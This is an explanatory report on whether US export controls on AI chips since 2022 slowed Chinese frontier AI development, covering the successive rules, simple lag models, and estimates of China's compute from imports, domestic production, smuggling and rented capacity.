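# Measuring whether chip export controls slowed frontier AI development

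## What the controls restrict and how they were meant to work

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. One purpose was to keep Chinese companies behind American ones in developing the most capable AI models. Chinese models are some months behind. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, attributes this gap to the shortage of computing power that the controls created. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, another Washington policy group, treats the Chinese company DeepSeek's strong models as a sign that developers can adapt to such a shortage. The effect of the controls is hard to determine because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without them.

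### Chips, training and the companies that supply them

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that combines them with an input, such as a question, to compute an output. Nearly all of that computation is multiplication of large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built to draw images for games, suit this task because they do many multiplications at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). An AI chip is a GPU for data centres, or a rival design that does the same work.

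Training is the process that sets the weights. The model predicts how a piece of text continues, and software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over trillions of words. A training run is this process from start to finish, and for a leading model it can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Developers also need chips for the many small runs that test ideas before a large one, and for inference, the use of a finished model to answer users. Many of the leading Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning that their developers publish the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. This makes it easy for outsiders to test them.

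A chip's usefulness depends on its arithmetic speed, but also on how quickly it can exchange data with other chips and read from memory. A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so slow connections between them slow the whole run. During inference, a chip repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory as it produces an answer, so memory speed often limits how fast it can respond. These differences matter for the export rules because a chipmaker can reduce one of these speeds without reducing the others.

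Very few companies supply this hardware. According to the American Action Forum, chips designed by Nvidia made up 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, those designed by Google 18 percent and those designed by Amazon 11 percent, while the Chinese company Huawei had a small but growing share. The production of chipmaking machines is similarly concentrated, with the United States, Europe and Japan accounting for 89 percent of the value added in that industry. China has its own data, engineers and factories, so computing power is one of the few ingredients of AI that other governments can withhold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power convenient to regulate. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can prevent buyers from getting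 chips, and the number of operations can be counted. Algorithms and trained models can't be regulated in the same way because anyone can copy them.

"Compute governance" is the general name for regulating AI through computing power, and some forms of it are milder than export controls. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents, on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a set size, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. These rules require information or precautions but do not limit the developer's supply of chips. The chip controls have reduced the computing power available to one country's developers but not another's for four years, which makes them the main test of whether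 limits on compute slow AI development.

### The first rules, and the chips that Nvidia made to fit them

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China chips above certain performance limits or computers containing them. The requirement also covered equipment, software and know-how for making advanced chips in China. *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, called the result an "effective embargo". Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100, became unavailable to Chinese buyers. Selling chips below the limits remained legal, as did renting the restricted chips in data centres outside China.

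BIS scored a chip's processing power by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so lowering either figure below its limit removed the requirement. Nvidia designed the H800 to avoid the requirement in this way. It kept the H100's full arithmetic speed, which gave it a score more than three times the limit, but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies could buy it legally for much of 2023, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. A training run that seems to show the controls failed may therefore have used chips that the controls allowed at the time.

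BIS closed this route in October 2023 with a new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17. BIS dropped the condition on data exchange, so processing power alone could bring a chip under control, and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. It extended the licence requirement to more countries through which chips might travel, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery. Exporters had to notify BIS about certain chips just below the main limit, while chips for consumer products got an exemption, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

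Nvidia then produced the H20, which performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Multiplying 148 by the bit length of 16 gives 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the notification band began.

| Chip | Processing score | Exchange with other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted since October 2022 |
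| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Legal until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | Legal until April 2025; licences possible again from July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The H20 does arithmetic at less than a sixth of the H100's speed, so a large training run needs many more of them. But its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it much better for inference than its score suggests. Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of H20s, worth $12 billion to $15 billion to Nvidia in 2024, according to Brookings. Anyone counting chips sold to China that year has to decide how much weight to give an H20, and the right weight differs for training and inference.

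In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Chinese chipmakers needed this memory for their own designs. BIS also restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended American jurisdiction over equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Memory already packaged inside a permitted chip stayed legal, so the H20 remained on sale.

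### Reversals in 2025 and the end of unrestricted renting

The Biden administration's last large measure, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have divided the world into allies with unrestricted access to chips, countries of concern with almost no access, and a large middle group subject to quotas and licences. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. The quotas never restricted anyone, but they would have limited the growth of data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent capacity.

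Policy on the H20 reversed more quickly. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for it, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department said it would grant those licences. Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Since the summer of 2025, part of the shortage has been Beijing's choice, which makes the effect of American policy harder to measure. Brookings argues that Beijing did this because Washington had shown it would cut off a chip once Chinese developers relied on it. If so, the controls are still an indirect cause. But Chinese officials also want a domestic chip industry for its own sake, and might have pushed companies towards domestic chips anyway.

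President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made the change formal on January 15, 2026. For chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with a case-by-case review. Officials set these limits so that the H200 and AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, would qualify. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not make American customers wait longer, and that shipments of a product to China would not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits, as did H200s for Chinese-owned data centres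 abroad.

On paper this was a large relaxation. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The US licensed the sale of about 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story based on House committee figures. But in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that "very few" had reached China. Several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 each, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s there. Approvals are therefore a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers had.

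Chinese companies could still rent computing power throughout this period. BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export because no hardware or software changes hands, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From November 2023, a Chinese company needed a licence to have Nvidia's best chips delivered to its own data centre in Singapore, a requirement that BIS restated in May 2026. But American controls did not generally prevent the Chinese company from using the chips if a Singaporean company owned them.

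Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's legal alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million on the same processing score, summed over a site or linked sites. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than a leading training run uses. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Renting below the threshold is still legal, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes exemptions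 for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, and for American-headquartered companies in those five countries that file monthly reports. People familiar with two Chinese developers already expect delays, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). However, almost everything researchers have measured so far dates from before the rule, when renting was open.

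### What officials said they wanted

The official reasons in 2022 were mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its October 7 press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that the controls would restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". It listed weapons of mass destruction, military planning, autonomous systems and human rights abuses as uses of concern. In the text of the 2023 rule, BIS applied the same military reasoning to AI models, saying that advanced models can improve the design and use of weapons and that China wanted them in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS added that it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade.

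Officials also discussed a broader aim from the start. Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that BIS officials who briefed the public that October cited a speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, on the need to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. A lead can grow because the follower slows down or because the leader speeds up, and only the former would show that the controls slowed anyone.

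The balance among these aims has since shifted. In the H200 rule of January 2026, BIS sought to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a much looser goal than holding them down. Brookings describes the sales as an attempt to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips so that they would not develop their own. The remote-access rule moved back toward restriction. Its text, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is about undermining the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a continuing dispute in Washington between people who want to use the American lead in compute while it lasts and people who think tight controls hasten China's self-reliance.

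Slowing Chinese AI was one of several aims, and evidence about it cannot settle whether the controls achieved the others. Even if Chinese companies had kept pace at the frontier, the Chinese military might still have had less computing power than it wanted. Slowing Chinese AI also did not require stopping it. The American Action Forum compares the controls with Cold War export restrictions, which delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it, and thinks we should expect no more than delay now.

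### From fewer chips to later models

The controls act on models only through a chain of intermediate effects:

1. Chinese companies obtain fewer advanced chips, or worse ones.
2. Their installed compute, the total capacity that they own or can use, grows more slowly than it would have done.
3. With less to divide among training, experiments and inference, developers test fewer ideas, make smaller training runs or serve fewer users.
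4. Their models turn out weaker than they would have been, or come out later.

The restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Chinese factories can make to replace the blocked imports. This effect takes years to build up, whereas a ban on a finished chip stops new sales within weeks.

Each step can fail. Smuggled chips, rented chips and Huawei's chips make up for some of the lost imports, so installed compute may fall by less than sales do. A developer short of capacity may protect its largest training run and limit users' access instead. Better algorithms and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) can both produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

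Researchers use different evidence for different parts of this chain. Sales records and smuggling estimates help measure chip supply and installed compute. FLOP estimates show how large the training runs were. Benchmark scores and release dates describe the finished models, which also depend on talent, money, data and management. A lag in the models is therefore weak evidence about the controls unless there was also a shortage at the steps in between. If chips were scarce but the models came out on time, the effect of the controls is harder to judge, because developers may have found ways around the scarcity or might have done even better without it.

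## What "slowed" means and what theory predicts

The controls slowed a Chinese developer if it reached a given level of capability later than it would have without them. The actual date is public, but researchers can only estimate the date in the counterfactual, where the controls were never imposed.

A constant gap between American and Chinese models could mean that the controls slowed Chinese developers, had no effect, or helped them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese models were eight months behind in 2022 and are eight months behind today. If Chinese developers were catching up in 2022 and would now be only two months behind without the controls, the controls slowed them by six months. If the gap would have stayed at eight months anyway, the controls had no effect. If American companies were increasing their lead and the gap would have reached twelve months, the controls reduced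 it by four, perhaps by pushing Chinese developers to find better methods.

The example also assumes that American models would have come out on the same dates without the controls. The controls cost Nvidia sales in China and may have left more chips for American buyers, and either effect could have changed those dates.

Counterfactuals also differ in which restrictions they remove. Before the October 2022 rules, American pressure had already stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which would otherwise have received one in 2019. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that with the machine, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Removing only the 2022 rules gives Chinese developers access to Nvidia's chips. If the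 counterfactual also allows the ASML sale, they have a strong domestic supply too, and the estimated effect of the restrictions is larger.

### Delay, slower growth and limited deployment

Suppose a developer loses six months, once, moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Every later model then comes out six months late, but the delay doesn't grow. If the developer's compute instead grows more slowly than it would have without the controls, the delay gets longer with every model. For the first year or two these effects can look identical, since both make models a few months late.

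The controls can also limit how widely a company deploys its models without making its best model worse. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek had to restrict outside developers' access after releasing R1 in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. The same article cites press reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be idle, so a chip shortage is not the only possible explanation for slow uptake. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's power will depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Benchmarks measure only capability, because testing a model requires just one working copy, so a country could match its rival on every benchmark and still have far less AI in use.

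### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

"How far behind" has two meanings. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If a follower is 7 points behind and gains 10 points a year, the leader passed the follower's present score six months ago, but the follower needs more than eight months to reach the leader's present score. A year later, the follower would be 11 points behind, and the two lags would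 have grown to about nine and thirteen months.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out both lags for Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. American models had reached its estimated ECI score between 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier, or 6.1 months earlier on fitted trend lines. Looking forward, the Chinese trend would match Mythos Preview, a stronger model from the American company Anthropic, in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release. Part of the difference comes from where the clock starts. Mythos Preview came out three months before Kimi-K3, so someone counting from Kimi-K3's announcement would get a wait of less than eight months. The forward-looking figure is also a forecast, and its error range runs from under nine months to over fourteen.

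### From a compute deficit to a lag

Theory can predict the lag from the size of the compute shortage. The calculation uses "effective compute", the number of operations in a training run multiplied by an efficiency factor. A new method that reaches the same capability with half the operations doubles the efficiency factor.

Let the leader's training compute grow by a factor *g* each year, and let algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of compute, improve by a factor *a*. The leader's effective compute then grows by *g* × *a* a year. The follower has *k* times less compute, grows at the same rate and learns of every new method at once. It reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown *k*-fold, which takes *L* years, where (*g* × *a*)^*L* = *k*. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

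*L* = ln *k* / ln(*g* × *a*)

If compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold a year, a tenfold deficit corresponds to a lag of ln 10 / ln 12 years, or about 11 months. With hardware growth alone, the lag is ln 10 / ln 4 years, or about 20 months.

These inputs are illustrative, but they have some basis in published estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the largest training runs grew fourfold a year over the past decade, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of efficiency growth, all near three- or fourfold a year. More recent figures are higher. Epoch AI now estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for efficiency, counting better data and the later stages of training, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

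| Growth in compute per year (*g*) | Growth in efficiency per year (*a*) | Lag for a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 20 months |
| 4 | 3 | 11 months |
| 5 | 2 | 12 months |
| 5 | 10 | 7 months |
| 5 | 50 | 5 months |
| 2.5 | 10 | 9 months |

The central estimates give a lag of seven months, which matches the average that Epoch AI has measured between Chinese and American models. The match is only weak confirmation, because the uncertainty about efficiency alone allows anything from five to twelve months, and the tenfold deficit is a round number. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, which implies that effective compute grows only about three- to tenfold a year.

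Efficiency may matter even more for followers, who only need to reproduce what others have already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. Its weighted estimate, a sixtyfold fall each year, would cut the lag to less than five months. One reader objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two American models that used a lot of compute inefficiently and were therefore easy to match with less. That seems a good reason not to use the figure to estimate a lag behind the best American developers.

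The last row of the table uses the growth rate of worldwide AI chip sales, 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top companies have been growing faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do indefinitely. If their growth slows towards the rate of chip production, the same tenfold deficit will mean a longer lag, because each year of growth closes less of the gap.

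Faster efficiency gains shorten the lag but don't remove the follower's disadvantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of these gains. The "access effect" is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The "performance effect" is that every developer gets better performance from the same budget. The largest investor benefits from the performance effect too, so it stays ahead. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, where the leader can't improve any further and others catch up.

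### When ideas spread slowly or growth is unequal

The formula assumes that the follower learns of new methods immediately. If it learns of them six months late, the lag in the illustrative case rises from 11 months to about 14. Some delay is unavoidable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need a new training run, perhaps three months long, to use it.

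Distillation shortens the lag. According to Epoch AI, weak evidence suggests that it can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A threefold saving would turn a tenfold compute deficit into a 3.3-fold one and reduce the lag from 11 months to about six. But distillation can't take the follower past the leader, and it depends on the leader offering its best models to the public.

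The effect of unequal growth accumulates. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's grows threefold, a tenfold deficit becomes 13-fold after one year and 18-fold after two. The backward-looking lag then lengthens by about 1.4 months a year, even if every new method spreads immediately.

Efficiency may also depend on compute, because developers need chips to test new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, for an AI system to complete it with a given reliability. The model assumes that experimental compute is the only input that limits research on algorithms and that ideas may get harder to find. Under these assumptions, efficiency growth is proportional to experimental compute growth in the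 long run, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes that share the same algorithms, first within the Llama 3.1 family and then within Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as the theory requires, but they do not consider two families decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes a different kind of diminishing returns, in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. A developer with a tenth of the leader's research compute would then advance at about a third of the leader's pace from the same starting point.

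Under either model, a Chinese developer that had to find its own methods would fall behind through both smaller training runs and slower research. One that can copy methods avoids much of the harm from slower research. The predicted effect therefore depends about as much on how freely methods spread from the US to China as on the number of chips.

### How much of the deficit the controls explain

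For frontier models, the compute deficit that matters is the one between the leading developers. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the American lead in national compute at fivefold but expected a lag of only three to six months. American chips are divided among many companies, and the group imagined China pooling most of its own. The leading American project would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one. At the illustrative growth rates, a fivefold deficit produces a lag of nearly eight months, and a twofold deficit produces one of little more than three.

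The controls are also only one cause of the deficit. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the smaller scale of Chinese AI companies to the controls, the weakness and scarcity of domestic chips, and much less access to capital. Because the formula uses logarithms, causes that multiply to produce the deficit each add a separate number of months to the lag. AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that the controls made compute 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones. Multiplying 4 by 1.6 gives a 6.4-fold deficit and, with the illustrative growth rates, a lag of nine months, of which the higher price accounts for a little over two.

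This division probably understates the effect of the controls. Chinese companies may spend less partly because they can't buy the chips they want, in which case some of the other seven months is also due to the controls. But it shows how American policy could account for fairly little of a real and sizeable lag.

### Why the effect may come late and then grow

A ban stops new sales but leaves existing chips running. If a company's compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, a total ban leaves it with 40 percent of what it would have had after one year and 16 percent after two. Stockpiles and leaks delay the shortage further. AI Futures Project attributes DeepSeek's success to a large purchase of chips just before the controls took effect, and Astral Codex Ten says the best-known Chinese models were made mainly with stockpiled and smuggled American chips. Construction time adds to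 the delay, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. The remote-access rule of November 2026 could hardly affect a finished model before 2027.

The claim that export controls take time to work can explain any missing effect, so it is of little use without dates. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2024) estimated how much more it would cost to train a frontier model without access to hardware improvements after 2020: nearly four times as much in 2024, five times in 2025 and about ten times by 2027. But he expected developers without that access to be only two to three years behind, because efficiency gains would keep making older capabilities cheaper. The formula gives a similar lag, about 28 months for a tenfold deficit, if compute does not grow and efficiency doubles every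 8.4 months, as Scharre assumed. A shorter lag does not refute his reasoning, because he was describing controls that worked perfectly, and Chinese companies have since obtained better chips through legal sales, smuggling and renting.

Several arguments, including one from engineering, suggest that the effect will grow as training runs get larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which would use more energy and make the work harder to divide. This disadvantage is tolerable in a small cluster but much harder to manage in a very large one.

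Some new methods help more in larger training runs. In experiments described by Epoch AI, replacing an older network design with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer limited to smaller runs would gain less from the same published method. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats this dependence on scale as the central question for export controls, which could meaningfully slow development if new methods need more compute to be effective. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, DeepSeek-V3's most useful innovations were of this compute-dependent kind. However, the Transformer experiments were tiny by current standards, so applying the pattern to frontier runs is a long extrapolation.

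More domestic chips would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capability has stayed fairly stable because the gap in compute has, and that it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, the outcome depends on Chinese chip production, smuggling, renting and American policy, and Epoch makes no firm prediction.

### The prediction that scarcity helps

Critics of the controls predict that scarcity will make Chinese developers more inventive and give Chinese chipmakers more customers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) and the American Action Forum both cite DeepSeek as evidence that Chinese laboratories are adapting. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, expects the controls to defeat their own purpose by strengthening China's commitment to making its own chips.

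This argument has some logic, because a failed experiment with an untested method costs more in a larger training run, so the companies with the most compute may prefer methods they know, as Epoch AI notes. But finding new methods also takes compute, and each side can copy what the other publishes. Astral Codex Ten objects that researchers everywhere are already looking for savings as hard as they can, and that nobody proposes to help American companies by taking away their chips. On domestic supply, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. At least some of Huawei's chips would therefore exist without the controls too.

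Scarcity could lead to innovation and still slow developers down overall. If the controls triple a developer's compute deficit, the illustrative growth rates give a delay of just over five months. If the shortage also makes the developer 1.5 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, the delay falls to a little over three months. The controls would speed the developer up only if the efficiency gain exceeded the loss of compute.

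A short lag fits either prediction, but the two differ on how much capability Chinese developers should get from a given amount of compute. If scarcity induces innovation, Chinese developers should need less compute than American developers to build an equally good model at the same date. This advantage should have grown since October 2022, most of all at the companies that lost the most chips, and distillation should not account for it. If compute is simply a constraint, Chinese and American models trained with equal compute should be about equally good, and the lag should lengthen when the shortage gets worse and shorten when it eases. For domestic supply, the test is whether Chinese factories make more AI chips than they would have under the plans Beijing already had, and enough to replace the lost imports.

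## Counting the chips available to Chinese developers

Nobody publishes a full count of the AI chips that Chinese companies own or use, so researchers estimate it from sales figures, court cases, press reports and satellite images. The most complete public estimate is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It puts the total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s by early 2026, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Worldwide, the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents.

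An H100-equivalent is a unit of peak arithmetic speed. To convert a chip, researchers divide the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the figure for an H100. An H20 counts as 0.15, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, as about 2.5. ChinaTalk adds up four kinds of supply:

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main cause of error |
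|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | China's share of early A100 sales |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Real performance of the chips |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Shipments that nobody detected |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Cloud companies' silence about customers |

### Sales and production figures

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese buyers acquired about 200,000 A100s before October 2022. In the following year they bought 121,000 A800s, a version of the A100 with slower connections, and 116,000 H800s. They bought about 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 restriction. The A100 count is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip everywhere, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. The later counts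 are more certain because Nvidia made those models only for Chinese customers.

The count also depends heavily on the unit, as the H20 shows. 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed, but to nearly 1.8 million by memory speed, which matters more for serving users.

Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three-quarters of China's domestic supply, measured in H100-equivalents. Analysts estimate Huawei's output from the number of silicon wafers that the chipmaker SMIC sets aside for it, the number of processors on each wafer and the yield, which is the share of processors that work. They then check whether Huawei had enough memory to finish that many chips. Yields are a trade secret, but *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that put SMIC's below 50 percent, against 90 percent at the Taiwanese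 chipmaker TSMC for the same generation of chip. Estimates of output vary as a result. Blablová and Rahman repeat a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend 910B chips for 2024, while the research firm SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in that year and 805,000 in 2025.

A larger problem is how well the chips work. ChinaTalk counts an Ascend 910C as 77 percent of an H100, based on the chip's specifications, but Blablová and Rahman report that it reached only about 60 percent in DeepSeek's own tests. Using the lower figure would reduce the domestic total by about 110,000 H100-equivalents, or 12 percent. Neither figure includes the performance lost when thousands of chips work together.

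### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, June 2025) estimated that about 140,000 restricted chips reached China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a cumulative total of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would be about a third of the compute inside China.

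Epoch AI estimated the volume of smuggled chips in two ways. The first takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and press investigations and scales that figure up to account for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. These gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because both sets of evidence include some of the same chips. The first method also needs a detection rate, which could be from 10 to 80 percent. Epoch AI's best guess of 25 percent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

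Two alleged cases account for about nine-tenths of the documented volume. One involves $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000, mostly Blackwells, would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. The allegation that they went to China is unproven, and Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group.

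There are so few large cases that each new one shifts the total. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Supermicro case became public.

Trade records provide a partial check on estimates of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the difference consists of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it amounts to about 180,000 H100-equivalents from one country. This suggests that the bottom of the smuggling range is too low, but two countries' trade figures can also differ for reasons other than smuggling.

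### Rented capacity

Rented chips are the largest item in the count and the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the volume between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the total from press reports. The upper figure is all the capacity cloud companies had left to rent out after supplying the leading American developers, so it is an upper bound rather than a serious estimate. King thinks the true figure is near the bottom of the range if the reports are accurate.

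ChinaTalk reached its figure of about a million H100-equivalents by estimating a range for each known project and multiplying to account for undiscovered ones. The biggest unknown is a cluster that serves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at an Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. Smaller deals are better documented. For example, Tencent, another Chinese internet company, arranged access to 15,000 B200s in Japan for $1.2 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips equal about 37,500 H100s, or about 4% of ChinaTalk's total.

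Chinese developers seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data to distant sites. Training needs fast connections among the chips in a data centre, but the developer can be far away. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. An estimate of usable compute should therefore include rented chips, at least for the years before the remote-access rule of November 2026.

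### Two checks on the total

In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated China's compute from the workloads it runs. Chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Allowing for quiet periods and adding 128,000 for training gives a minimum stock of 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20 percent of installed chips are in use at any moment. Dividing the minimum stock by that share gives 2.8 million, the same as the supply count.

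The two authors worked independently, but the match between their figures is weak evidence because the result depends on an assumed share that nobody has measured. A share of 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and a share of 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

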